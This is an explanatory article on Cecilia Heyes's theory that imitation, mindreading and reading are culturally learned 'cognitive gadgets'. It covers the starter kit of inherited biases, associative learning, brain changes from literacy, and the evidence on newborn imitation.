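# Cognitive gadgets: culturally learned mechanisms between innate modules and general learning

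## Instincts, gadgets and general learning

Cognitive gadgets are ways of thinking that people get from their culture, much as they get their tools. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at the University of Oxford, set out the idea in her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*. She proposed that some of the abilities that most clearly separate humans from other animals, such as imitation, language and mindreading (ascribing beliefs, desires and other mental states), have no genetic blueprint of their own. Each child builds them out of information from other people, using learning processes that other animals share. Her proposal falls between two better-known positions in a long dispute about where the structure of the human mind comes from. Evolutionary psychologists hold that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms that evolved genetically, while their traditional opponents attribute nearly all of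 the mind's structure to a few general learning processes.

In this dispute, a cognitive mechanism is a mental process defined by the information it takes in and the computations it performs on that information. Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, uses the example of reading aloud. The mechanism turns script into speech, and it can differ between readers because one reader's version handles irregular spellings as well as regular ones.

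### The three positions

Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker pioneered evolutionary psychology in the 1990s. Its founding statement is a chapter by Tooby and Cosmides (1992), *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*. They described the mind as a set of information-processing mechanisms that natural selection produced in ancestral environments, many of them specialised for a single problem such as choosing a mate or acquiring a language. On this view, a specialised mechanism has built-in content, so it treats potential mates differently from potential food before any experience of either. Culture is then largely "the manufactured product of evolved psychological mechanisms". Pinker compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife, an image that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* uses to sum up the whole school.

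Buller (2000) reconstructs the reasoning in two steps. First, our ancestors faced many different problems, each of which called for its own kind of solution, and no single general mechanism could have solved them all. Second, a separate mechanism therefore evolved for each problem. The argument depends mostly on the claim about general mechanisms, which Cosmides and Tooby supported with the example of a woman who picks a mate by the same taste preferences she uses to pick nutritious food. She would choose badly, and a mind designed this way would soon die out.

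They also had a more general argument, based on what computer scientists call combinatorial explosion. If a creature can do only one of 100 things each minute, there are 100ⁿ possible sequences of behaviour after *n* minutes, which makes 10,000 after two minutes, a trillion after six and 10¹²⁰ after an hour. Nearly all of these would be useless or fatal, and no creature could compare them one by one. Learning has the same problem, because infinitely many grammars are consistent with any finite sample of sentences. A learner therefore has to exclude most possibilities in advance, and Tooby and Cosmides argued that a narrow mechanism can exclude far more than a broad one. A frog's retina can contain a simple bug detector because insects resemble one another in ways that objects in general do not. A perfectly general mechanism could assume almost nothing, because its assumptions would have to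 be true of every situation.

The arithmetic is sound and shows that a learner needs guidance, but it doesn't show how much of that guidance has to come from genes. Tooby and Cosmides thought that flexible behaviour could evolve only together with built-in systems to steer it. Heyes proposes instead that a few inherited biases turn infants towards other people, whose talk, games and teaching have already narrowed the possibilities. In 1992 Tooby and Cosmides also cited artificial intelligence, where, they said, general systems kept failing at complex real-world tasks. That evidence no longer supports their case, because large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn grammar by a general rule, though from far more words than any child hears.

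The opposite position is harder to find in a pure form, and its best-known descriptions come from its opponents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates it with behaviourism and early artificial intelligence, which both pictured the mind as an all-purpose problem solver that applies a few principles to everything. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) call the mechanisms of such a mind "general purpose, content independent, and equipotential". Equipotential means that they learn any one thing as readily as any other. Domain-general learning follows the same rules whatever its subject matter. The standard example is associative learning, in which an animal links events that occur together, as Pavlov's dogs linked a bell with food, or links an action with its reward.

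Heyes agrees with this second camp that general learning is powerful. In *Cognitive gadgets*, an essay for general readers, Heyes (2019) also agrees with evolutionary psychologists that human success depends on computational mechanisms specialised for particular tasks, but she thinks they were wrong about where those mechanisms come from. She also rejects the blank slate. Babies inherit what she calls a starter kit: a sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and strong general capacities for learning, memory and self-control. The kit contains no plan for imitation or mindreading.

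Heyes calls a distinctively human cognitive mechanism a cognitive instinct if it owes its form mainly to selection on genetic variants, and a cognitive gadget if it owes its form mainly to selection on cultural variants. Each person builds gadgets through social interaction. Reading is the clearest example of a gadget, because writing is too recent for humans to have evolved genetic adaptations for it. The word "mainly" leaves room for other influences in both cases, but some critics argue that the choice between instinct and gadget is a false one.

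### Specialised is not the same as innate

Much of the dispute confuses whether a mechanism is specialised with how it became so. The word "module" encourages this confusion. Butterfill (2007), in *What Are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, points out that the philosopher Jerry Fodor stipulated in 1983 that modules, his term for certain specialised mechanisms, are innately specified. Other researchers treat innateness as a separate matter, and here "module" means any mechanism specialised for one kind of task or information. A mechanism can then be specialised or general, and innate or learned, which gives four possible combinations.

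| | Form comes mainly from genetic inheritance | Form comes mainly from learning |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | A frog's bug detector; human grammar, if Pinker is right | Reading; recognising a face as a whole, which takes experience of a great many faces |
| General | Associative learning | The share of working memory and impulse control that upbringing and culture add |

Tooby and Cosmides put most of the mind in the top left cell. On the blank-slate view, nearly everything belongs in the bottom row. Heyes puts the distinctively human mechanisms in the top right. Face recognition is also in that cell, as an example of a specialised mechanism that is learned but isn't a gadget. A child needs to see faces to learn to recognise them, but nobody has to pass on a way of doing it.

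Heyes credits the idea of acquired modules to the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith. In *Beyond Modularity*, Karmiloff-Smith argued against Fodor that the mind forms modules gradually, in a process she named modularization, rather than starting out with them. She argued that small inherited predispositions help by focusing an infant's attention on the right input. Karmiloff-Smith (1998) later described these starting points as "domain-relevant", becoming domain-specific only through development and particular experiences. Heyes adds that the information for distinctively human mechanisms comes mostly from other people, and that the finished mechanisms work well because of cultural selection.

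A dedicated patch of brain tissue, or a disorder that damages one ability and spares the rest, suggests that the ability is specialised. It is little evidence of where the ability came from, because reading, which is learned, has both. Claims of specialisation also need testing. Evolutionary psychologists long treated cheater detection, the ability to notice people who take a benefit while breaking the rule attached to it, as a model instinct. People do check a rule about underage drinking much better than a rule of the same logical form about abstract Ps and Qs. But Heyes notes that they do equally well with safety rules, such as one about keeping loaded guns locked away, where nobody is cheating anyone. She concludes that people are practised at reasoning about other people. A defender of instincts could answer that a second instinct handles dangers, and the result alone does not rule that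 out.

### Grist and mills

Heyes proposes that people inherit many of the mechanisms they think with from their culture, which is a stronger claim than the widely accepted one that culture supplies beliefs and skills. In her 2012 article *Grist and mills*, she explained the difference using the image of a mill and the grain it grinds. Grist is what people think, do and make, such as alphabets, marriage rules and the idea of electricity. Mills are the mechanisms they think with, such as the process that converts letters into sounds during reading. On the usual view, people inherit the mills genetically and use them to take in cultural grist.

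On this point she disagrees with evolutionary psychologists and with most researchers who study cultural evolution. Stanford (2019) observes in *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* that both groups commonly assume cultural evolution could not have begun without an innate capacity for imitation or innate elements of mindreading.

Another reason Heyes separates mills from grist is that a theory of selection needs variants that can be counted, and beliefs and customs are hard to count. Researchers have only common sense to decide whether eating spicy food is one behaviour or several. Mechanisms are easier to count because cognitive science specifies them by what they compute and assumes that each brain has one of each type. This advantage depends on having a good model of the mechanism, which researchers have for reading. The distinction is less clear for mindreading, because a child who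 learns the concept of a false belief acquires both something that looks like grist and a new way of processing other people's behaviour.

According to Cecilia Heyes's profile page at All Souls College, current work extends the framework from knowledge and skill to motivation and value, or what people want and care about.

### Nature, nurture and culture

Everyone in this debate agrees that mental abilities depend on both genes and surroundings. Heyes still thinks researchers should try to separate the contributions, because an explanation that lists every influence equally is as useless as Lewis Carroll's map on a scale of a mile to the mile. She sorts the contributions by how information reaches the developing child. Nature is information the child inherits genetically, nurture is information it derives from direct contact with its surroundings, and culture is information it inherits through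 social interaction.

The restriction to information excludes many social effects. Olivier Morin objected that the book gives no reason to think mindreading is more like literacy than like puberty, which also responds to the social environment: girls whose fathers are absent tend to reach it earlier. Heyes (2019), in *Testing cognitive gadgets*, replied that in such a case social circumstances change only the timing of a process, whereas literacy teaching determines what the new system does and in what order its parts develop. For mindreading to count as a gadget, the evidence has to show that other people supply the content of the ability, not just that their company speeds up its development.

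### Three senses of cultural evolution

"Cultural evolution" has three increasingly strong senses, which sailors' knots can illustrate. In the historical sense, it means only that knots differ between groups and change over time. In the populational sense, the change is the sum of many episodes of one sailor learning a knot from another. The selectionist sense adds a Darwinian process in which sailors produce variant knots, some variants get passed on more than others, and learners retain them well enough for improvements to build up.

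Heyes needs the selectionist sense because she wants to explain why human cognitive mechanisms do their jobs reasonably well. Cultural selection could explain this without anyone planning it, whereas a record of change or a count of learning episodes could not. Heyes (2020), in *Culture*, stresses that learners need not understand why a variant works, as long as better variants are copied more often. Birch and Heyes (2020), in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, distinguish two forms of success. People with a useful variant may have more children, who learn it from them, or they may attract more learners, whether or not those learners are their children.

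This commitment makes the theory more ambitious and harder to confirm. Evidence that children learn to read minds from their parents would support the populational claim. The selectionist claim also requires that better ways of reading minds spread because they were better, and developmental experiments do not test that.

### Poverty and wealth of the stimulus

Heyes turns a well-known argument for innateness into a test for deciding between nature and the other two sources. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little language, and too little of the right kind, to work out its grammar from scratch. Where there is such a "poverty of the stimulus", genes must make up the shortfall. In the opposite case, "wealth of the stimulus", the child's environment contains at least enough usable information to account for the finished mechanism, which points to learning of some kind.

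A further step separates nurture from culture. The source is nurture if an ability varies with the child's present surroundings, and with information that a child could pick up alone or through the simple social learning found in many animals. Culture is the better explanation if the ability varies with longer-term features of the environment, which may be absent while the child is developing, or with information available only through cultural learning. Heyes uses "cultural learning" to mean social learning by processes specialised for passing on culture, such as teaching and conversation.

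The most direct way to apply the test is a training study. To find out whether conversation builds mindreading, for instance, researchers can give some children extra talk about what people think, and see whether they come to ascribe beliefs better than children who went without. Most of the evidence, however, comes from differences that already exist:

- Across ages, researchers ask whether an ability appears before or after the relevant experience.
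- Within a population, they compare individuals or groups who have had different opportunities to learn, or identical twins with fraternal ones.
- Comparisons between populations look for variation that follows local practice. Heyes cites studies in which people from mainland China relied on social learning more than Britons did, and in which Fijians were less inclined than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education.
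- Comparisons between species can show that an ability needs no special equipment. Red-footed tortoises live alone in the wild and still learn from social cues in the laboratory, which suggests that simple social learning does not depend on a mechanism that evolved for social life.

Each of these lines of evidence has a weakness. Parents who talk a great deal about minds also pass on their genes, so genes could also explain a correlation between their talk and their children's skill. A training study avoids that problem, but it shows only that experience can change a mechanism, not that experience built it. Heyes accepts that such results support an inference to the best explanation rather than a deductive proof. Wealth of information is also inconclusive, since a child may have enough information available and still rely on an inherited head start. Roige and Carruthers, two of her critics,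 argue that an innate learning system could accommodate all the evidence of learning that she cites. Heyes grants that this must be true at some level, but replies that a result supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory only accommodates it afterwards. Her reply is fair wherever the two theories predict different things.

The same question arises for large language models. Developers first pretrain a neural network on a vast body of text, adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. They then post-train it on chosen examples, feedback or rewards so that it answers questions and follows instructions. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) notes that later training on examples works only if the pretrained model is large enough, and that language carries abstractions which evolved culturally. The prediction rule is the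 same whatever the text is about, so a specialised ability in the finished model might come from the text, the design of the network or the post-training. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) proposes using such models to discover which capacities a learner can acquire purely through cultural transmission. Researchers can also train models on carefully chosen data to test which input an ability requires, a method that *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) calls controlled rearing.

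## What children inherit genetically, and how reading is built on it

Infants can't benefit from information from other people if they avoid them, ignore them or cannot learn from them. Heyes's starter kit therefore has four parts: temperament, attention biases, associative learning, and executive functions (the capacities for controlling one's own thought and action). Heyes calls these "Small Ordinary" changes, and she thinks children use them to build "Big Special" mechanisms. She considers the human kit very similar to a chimpanzee's. The evidence is stronger for some parts than for others, and she has since largely given up her original claim about executive functions.

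### Temperament

Heyes thinks humans became more tolerant of one another than their primate ancestors, and keener on social rewards. The evidence for tolerance comes partly from skulls, which took on more feminine proportions over the last 200,000 years. Studies of domestication in wolves and other species suggest that skulls may have changed because selection lowered the activity of androgens, the hormones that include testosterone. Selection may have favoured people with lower androgen activity because they were less likely to start or provoke fights. This evidence is indirect, because hormone activity is inferred from skull shape, and temperament from hormone activity.

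Infants seem to take unusual pleasure in events they can predict or control, such as a face that smiles whenever they coo. Heyes suggests that a change in the oxytocin system may explain this.

Both changes matter, though neither adds a new way of thinking. A tolerant child can spend time near many skilled people besides its mother, and a child who enjoys social rewards will tend to act in whatever way earns them.

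### Attention to faces and voices

Newborns turn their heads to follow three dark blobs for longer when the blobs are arranged like two eyes and a mouth than when the same pattern is upside down. They also suck harder on a dummy to hear speech than to hear synthetic sounds of similar pitch. Heyes treats both preferences as inborn and says other primates lack them. A third preference, for the way living things move, is common among animals.

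The face bias can be small. Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*, showed 130 newborns a video with a smiling woman on one side and a row of swinging pendulum balls on the other. The babies, who were 33 hours old on average, spent 54.75% of their looking time on the face. Girls averaged 58.5%, while boys split their time almost evenly, with 51.2% on the face. The two sides also differed in colour, contrast and type of movement, so it is unclear which feature drew the girls' attention. An earlier meta-analysis of 20 experiments found no overall sex difference in how newborns attend to faces.

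Boys nonetheless grow up to follow other people's gaze, imitate and talk. Perhaps the pendulum was interesting enough to hide their preference, or perhaps a very slight bias is enough for development. Gerrans (2023) stresses the second possibility in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets*, arguing that a bias towards the barest sketch of a face can be enough if following it brings strong rewards, and that touch or a warm tone of voice can supply those rewards without any specifically social mechanism. Researchers should also be careful about treating social attention as a single trait, because *Lack of concordance among infant social attention measures* reports that different measures of it in infants do not agree.

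In a commentary on Heyes's précis, the neuroscientists Gian Domenico Iannetti and Giorgio Vallortigara argue that infants inherit more than a bias. They cite a 2019 study that recorded electrical brain activity in babies one to four days old. Upright face-like patterns produced a stronger response than inverted ones, in a network that largely overlaps with the one adults use for faces. The response was also weaker in older babies than in younger ones, whereas a response learned through exposure should grow. Iannetti and Vallortigara conclude that genes tune the newborn's visual system to a crude template, which exposure to real faces then refines. They add that without such a template, infants would have neither the time nor the opportunity to build a representation of faces through general learning.

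Heyes replied that her starter kit already included an inborn face bias. She defines the bias as whatever makes newborns attend more to face-like patterns, so it can remain a foundation for learning even if one neural response fades. Her reply answers the charge that she denies inborn face preferences, but it leaves open how much structure comes with them. The overlap with the adult network favours a richer inheritance than three blobs would suggest. Animal work shows that a rough template can be enough. Newly hatched chicks prefer face-like patterns, and a polecat's features attract them as strongly as a hen's do. According to *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain*, chicks also spend more time near a screen showing two hens approaching each other than near one showing them moving back to back.

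Experience then sharpens the human bias. By three months infants prefer human faces to those of other primates, and by four months they prefer faces that look straight at them. They also adapt to the faces around them. *Variations in face experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic affect infants’ preference* found that Japanese infants born during the pandemic preferred their mothers' faces to strangers' from as early as five months, even when both wore masks.

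### Learning from prediction errors

In Heyes's account, cognitive gadgets develop mainly through associative learning. Researchers have found this kind of learning in every animal group they have tested for it, vertebrate or invertebrate. Heyes sees no sign that the way it works changed in any major way during human evolution, but she thinks people probably form associations faster than other apes do, learn more of them at once and tie them more readily to particular contexts.

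The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the classic formal description of such learning in 1972. Their rule gives the change in an association after a single experience:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

*V* is the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome, or roughly how strongly the learner expects the outcome when the cue appears. ΔV is the change in that strength on one trial. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and it is zero when the outcome doesn't occur. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The term in brackets is therefore the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the learner expected. α and β reflect how noticeable the cue and the outcome are, and their product is the learning rate.

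With a learning rate of 0.3, a maximum of 1 and a single cue, learning runs like this:

| Trial | Strength before | Prediction error | Change (0.3 × error) | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

Each step is smaller than the last because the remaining prediction error is smaller. After *n* trials the strength is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or about 0.97 after ten. If the outcome then stops occurring, the error becomes negative and the strength falls.

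A purely quantitative change in the starter kit, such as a faster learning rate, could matter. A learner with a rate of 0.1 needs about ten trials to reach the strength that a learner with a rate of 0.3 reaches in three. A child who meets a useful pattern only a few times a day would benefit a good deal from the faster rate.

Because the error depends on all the cues together, a learner learns almost nothing about a cue that adds no new information. If a bell already predicts food perfectly, an animal that then sees a light along with the bell learns little about the light, an effect called blocking. The rule picks out informative cues whatever they are, which makes it domain-general.

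Heyes cites brain-imaging experiments suggesting that adults use computations based on prediction error both when they learn from their own rewards and when they learn from other people's advice.

### From a face preference to gaze-following

At two to four months, infants begin to shift their attention in the direction someone's eyes move. Between six and twelve months, they begin to follow a gaze more readily if the adult has just made eye contact, and they look back and forth between the adult's face and an object to check that they have found the right place. Some researchers interpret this sequence as a series of genetic adaptations switching on, including mindreading. Heyes argues that a preference for faces, combined with reward, can produce the whole sequence.

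Suppose an infant is watching its father's face because faces attract it. He looks to the left, and the infant happens to look the same way and sees a cat. The cat is interesting, so seeing it acts as a reward. With the numbers in the table, the infant's expectation of finding something worth seeing where its father looks rises from 0 to 0.30. Two more such episodes raise it to 0.66. The same process strengthens the action that led to the reward, so the infant becomes more likely to turn its eyes when he turns his, without needing to understand that he sees anything.

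The preference for gaze shifts that come after eye contact can develop in the same way. An adult who has just looked at a baby is often about to show it something, while an adult who glances around the room may be looking at nothing in particular. Suppose, for illustration, that the baby finds something interesting 80% of the time when a gaze shift comes after eye contact and 30% of the time otherwise. If a cue leads to the outcome with probability *p*, the average change in the expectation V is zero when *p*(1 − V) = (1 − *p*)V, which means V = *p*. The two expectations therefore settle around 0.8 and 0.3, and the infant follows gaze much more after eye contact.

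The example shows that general learning would be enough if adults' gaze predicted interesting things well enough, but not that infants actually learn to follow gaze this way. If they do, they should also learn to follow any equally noticeable cue that predicts interesting things equally well, such as a light that swivels towards toys. If they instead have a mechanism that evolved for gaze, they should follow eyes more readily than the eyes' predictive value can explain.

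### Are executive functions gadgets too?

Executive functions include inhibitory control (holding back an impulse), working memory (keeping information in mind while using it) and cognitive flexibility (switching between tasks or strategies). Heyes originally argued that genes, as well as upbringing and culture, had expanded all three in humans. Her main evidence was that the prefrontal cortex, the area at the front of the brain most involved in these functions, is disproportionately larger in humans than in chimpanzees and has more connections to evolutionarily older areas.

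In another commentary on Heyes's précis, Senne Braem and Bernhard Hommel used her standards to argue that executive functions are gadgets. Heyes had argued that people learn to imitate partly because training easily changes imitation, and training changes executive functions too. For example, people normally prefer repeating a task to switching, but this preference shrinks or disappears when experimenters reward switching or make it more frequent. Executive functions also depend heavily on context. The way people adjust their focus after a difficult trial can depend on whether they responded with a hand or a foot, and practice in "brain training" games rarely improves performance on anything else. If people inherited a ready-made, general-purpose controller, it should be less tied to the circumstances of practice.

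Braem and Hommel also point to differences between religious groups. Conflicting responses disrupted the actions of Dutch-style Calvinists less than those of matched controls, and the actions of Catholics more.

 

East Asian children often outperform Western children on tests of executive function. On one computer task, baboons, children and semi-nomadic adults from northern Namibia were better than North American adults at switching from a familiar strategy to a more efficient one. Such comparisons matter most for the claim about gadgets, because sensitivity to training and context shows only that people learn these functions. Heyes would count that learning as nurture unless other people supply what is learned.

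Executive functions are partly heritable, which is evidence against the view that they are culturally learned. Braem and Hommel answer that genes may affect what these functions depend on, such as the supply of dopamine in the brain, without specifying the functions themselves. Heritable differences in associative learning would also lead to heritable differences in anything people learn through it.

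Heyes largely accepted the argument. She now finds it plausible that human superiority in executive function comes from genetic changes to associative learning combined with social and cultural input. Her one immediate reservation is that wild animals also have executive functions but may not get enough of the right social interaction to build them. Her concession makes the theory simpler, but associative learning must now explain more. The enlarged prefrontal cortex would also need another role, perhaps supporting faster or more complex learning.

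Later fieldwork supports part of Braem and Hommel's case. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, gave typical executive-function tasks to children from industrialised societies with universal schooling and to children from rural communities without schools. They found profound differences between the groups, including some differences in kind. In the Harvard Gazette article *Taking a second look at executive function* (2025), Ivan Kroupin said that the capacities these tasks require are partly universal and partly culture-specific, and that formal schooling may be a source of the culture-specific part. Unfamiliar tests might also make unschooled children look less capable of self-control than they are in daily life. The interpretation remains in dispute, and Kroupin and colleagues answered two published critiques in *Reply to Mazzaferro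 et al. and Niebaum* (2026).

### A brain region for written words

Heyes's clearest example of a gadget is reading, because writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old. For most of that time few people could read, but today more than 80% of the world's population can, including many people whose recent ancestors had no use for writing. Genes for reading could not have spread that fast. The age of writing alone might not rule out genetic change, since genes for digesting milk in adulthood spread over a similar period.

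Skilled readers nevertheless seem to have a brain region dedicated to reading. The visual word form area, a patch of cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, responds strongly to written words. It is in much the same place in readers of different languages and scripts. Kubota, Joo and colleagues (2018), in *Word selectivity in high-level visual cortex and reading skill*, found that only skilled readers had a region that responded more to words than to objects.

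The best-known evidence that literacy creates this response comes from a 2010 study by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, to compare 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. Literacy was associated with a stronger response to script in the word form area and stronger early visual responses. In readers, written sentences also activated the whole left-hemisphere language network, according to the summary in *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal*. Part of the brain's speech system also responded more strongly to spoken language in people who could read.

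People who never learned to read usually differ from readers in other ways too, such as schooling and income. The late readers reduce this problem, because they also missed out on reading as children but still showed most of the changes. Training studies also suggest that learning to read causes such changes. *Training-related changes in early visual processing of functionally illiterate adults* followed 20 poor readers through an intensive literacy programme and 10 through ordinary courses, with 14 normal readers for comparison. Only the intensive programme strengthened the brain's early electrical response to words.

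Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, ran a randomised trial, which gives better evidence of cause. They assigned 48 five-year-olds to one of two summer camps before kindergarten. One camp taught letters, their sounds and how to blend them into words, and the other taught vocabulary, grammar and listening without any text. Both lasted 30 hours over two weeks, with the same balance of lessons and play. Before and after the camps, the researchers measured the magnetic fields produced by the children's brain activity as they looked at words, faces and cars.

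The children in the letter camp learned more letters and became better at sounding out three-letter strings that were not real words. The response to words relative to cars also changed differently in the two groups, in the part of the brain where adult readers have their word form area. Most of that difference came from an unpredicted fall in the language group's response to words. The letter group's response rose only slightly, and its members did not yet have a region that clearly responded more to words than to other images. Two weeks of teaching can therefore change this part of the brain, but a specialised reading area takes longer to form.

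### Reusing older circuits

No brain area can have evolved for reading, so the areas that reading uses must have had some other function. Dehaene's neuronal recycling hypothesis is that reading takes over circuits that evolved for recognising objects and faces. On this view, the older function limits how people can learn to read, and may lose some of its circuitry to reading.

The visual system initially treats mirror images as equivalent. This is useful for objects, since a cup is the same cup whether its handle points left or right, but it causes trouble with letters such as *b* and *d*, which differ only in direction. Beginning readers have to overcome this inherited tendency, as *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* explains in its discussion of Dehaene's hypothesis.

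Evidence that reading displaces other abilities is weaker. In the 2010 comparison, the word form area responded less to faces in readers than in illiterate adults. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, tested for displacement by scanning ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school. The response to words emerged in cortex that had been only weakly specialised for anything else, and responses to other kinds of picture stayed largely stable. Yeatman and colleagues found no trade-off either. Among the children who learned letters, those whose response to words grew most also tended to show more growth in their response to faces. Another study did find that, during primary school, some cortex that had responded to pictures of limbs came to respond to words instead, so competition may emerge over years. The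 safest version of Dehaene's proposal is that reading recruits flexible visual cortex and is shaped by some of its existing properties, without necessarily displacing other abilities.

Where the brain learns written symbols seems to depend on how people use the symbols as well as on how the symbols look. In *The VWFA Is the Home of Orthographic Learning*, Martin, Durisko and colleagues (2019) taught English readers an artificial alphabet in which pictures of houses stood for speech sounds. Houses normally activate a separate region that responds to places, but the learning occurred in the visual word form area.

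### How far the example of reading goes

Iannetti and Vallortigara object to Heyes's use of the brain scans. Many simple, non-cultural kinds of learning also increase activity across the cortex, and nobody claims that each of them builds a new mental mechanism. The word form area also responds to many images that contain no words, so activity there does not prove that a person is processing language. Inferring a particular mental process from activity in a particular brain area is a recognised error called reverse inference.

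In her response to the commentaries, Heyes includes the pair among critics who discuss gadgets as if they were parts of the brain. She sees a gadget as more like software that the brain runs.

Her answer works because the case for reading as a cognitive gadget does not depend on scans. The children in Yeatman's letter camp learned to pronounce letter strings they had never seen, so they had learned a procedure for converting letters into sounds, not just a list of words. Behaviour alone shows that the procedure is specialised and that teaching produced it. The scans add evidence about where the brain carries it out, and the objection is a fair warning against treating activity on a scan as proof of a new mechanism.

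Another objection, from the primatologist Andrew Whiten, is that literacy may rest on a genetic adaptation if evolution prepared human ancestors to interpret abstract signs such as animal tracks. Hunters can tell from marks in the dirt that an antelope with a lame calf passed an hour ago. Nobody can test this idea directly, because that would require a human-like species with no history of hunting. Heyes replied that her definition of a gadget already allows for genetic influences. An inherited talent for interpreting signs would make reading easier to learn, but it would not contain the rules that link letters to sounds.

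Reading therefore shows that general learning, working on inherited visual and language systems, can build a specialised mechanism from what other people teach. Heyes uses this point when she compares reading print with reading minds.

The example of reading does not prove that imitation or mindreading arose in the same way. Nobody can show that these abilities originated too recently for genetic evolution to explain them, and they appear without the years of deliberate lessons that reading takes. People also design scripts and literacy programmes, whereas Heyes thinks imitation and mindreading are unlikely to have come from deliberate design. For each of these two abilities, she needs separate evidence that ordinary social life provides enough of the right experience.

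## How learning could produce the ability to imitate

A baby who copies her father's smile can see his face but can only feel her own. The look of a smile doesn't show which muscles produce it, so she needs some way to link what she sees to what she does. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem.

Some kinds of copying avoid the problem. A child who repeats a word hears both versions and can compare them. Facial expressions and whole-body movements are much harder to copy. They matter most for imitation in Heyes's narrow sense, which is copying how another person's limbs, face or trunk move in relation to each other. In her example, a boy walks along with a group of men. Heading in the same direction isn't imitation, but clasping his hands behind his back as they do is, and he can't see his own hands there.

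### An inherited matching device or a learned link

In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies in their first weeks copied adults' facial expressions and hand movements. Jean Piaget's then-dominant theory held that such imitation began many months later. Meltzoff and Moore concluded that humans inherit a device for matching acts they see with acts they perform. In their theory, the device encodes both kinds of act in the same terms, as "organ relations" such as the position of the tongue relative to the lips, whether the information comes from the eyes or the muscles.

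Heyes objects that the theory does not explain how a baby gets from a moving image to a description of organ relations, or from that description to commands for the muscles. Some researchers locate the mechanism in mirror neurons, brain cells first found in macaque monkeys that respond both when the animal performs an action and when it sees the action. Heyes thinks this still leaves unexplained how mirror neurons come to match sights with movements. Her objection shows that the theory is incomplete, but does not refute it, since an inherited mechanism could exist even if no one can yet describe how it works.

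In her own theory, associative sequence learning, she tries to fill the gap with processes that psychologists already know about. The theory has one part for familiar movements and another for new combinations of them.

Suppose a baby repeatedly watches her own hand as she closes it into a fist. Each time, the brain activity that produces the movement occurs together with the brain activity that registers how it looks. Associative learning gradually links the two, so that each activates the other. Heyes calls this link a matching vertical association. When the baby sees her father close his hand, it looks much like her own hand closing, so the sight activates her own fist-closing movement.

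A child can directly see her own hands move but not her own face, and Heyes proposes three other sources of paired experience. A mirror lets her see her face while she moves it. An adult who imitates her shows her roughly what she has just done. In synchronous activities, such as dancing or clapping games, she makes a movement while watching other people make the same one.

The child does not have to recognise a match in any of these cases. Associative learning links any sight and movement that reliably go together, so a baby who always saw raised eyebrows when she smiled would come to smile at raised eyebrows. Children learn matching links because their surroundings supply matching pairs more often than mismatched ones. Heyes therefore attributes most of the human advantage over other animals in imitation to mirrors, games, drills and other cultural practices, and much less to a greater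 inborn capacity for learning.

### Copying something new

Linking single movements would not be enough for a child to learn a new dance by watching it, so the model also includes two general processes that normally operate separately. Perceptual sequence learning records the order of events a person observes, while motor sequence learning stores the order of the person's own movements during practice, as when learning to ride a bicycle.

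Matching vertical associations connect the sight of an action with the movement that produces it. When a child watches a dancer raise her arms, turn and clap, the sight of each action activates the child's motor representation of it, in the same order. The child's motor system can then begin to learn the sequence before the child has performed it. Heyes compares this to understanding a new sentence made of familiar words.

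The sequence-learning part is essential because ordinary associative learning does not seem to be enough. *Social learning through associative processes* presents a computational model in which the link between a situation and a response changes only when the learner itself makes the response. A simulated animal that already copies the relevant movement can learn faster by watching, because copying leads it to act and collect the reward, but it cannot acquire a new skill by observation alone. Heyes's account avoids this limit only if the motor system can learn sequences from observed movements while the body stays still.

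### Can newborn babies imitate?

Newborns have had almost no time to learn from mirrors, games or being copied. If they could imitate facial expressions, this would be a clear case of the poverty of the stimulus and strong evidence for an inherited mechanism. For decades, some laboratories reported imitation in newborns while others found none.

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 infants at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. At each age an experimenter showed them nine gestures (four facial movements, two hand movements and three sounds) and two moving objects (a spoon poking out of a tube and a box opening). Each demonstration lasted a minute, alternating 15 seconds of action with 15 seconds of stillness. The researchers counted how often the babies made each of the nine gestures.

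Babies often stick out their tongues without a demonstration, so a baby who does it after seeing someone else do it may not be copying. To count as imitation, a gesture has to be more frequent after the matching demonstration than after others. Earlier experiments typically used one or two comparisons, whereas Oostenbroek and colleagues could compare each gesture with ten. They excluded sessions in which infants slept or cried, which left 64 infants for the analysis across all four ages, and found that none of the nine gestures met this criterion for imitation.

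Tongue protrusion came closest to looking like imitation. Infants stuck out their tongues more after seeing someone else do it than after seeing seven of the other demonstrations, but no more than after seeing an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. The choice of comparison could therefore create the appearance of imitation. The babies seemed to imitate at one week and at nine weeks when the open mouth was the only comparison, but at no age when the happy face was.

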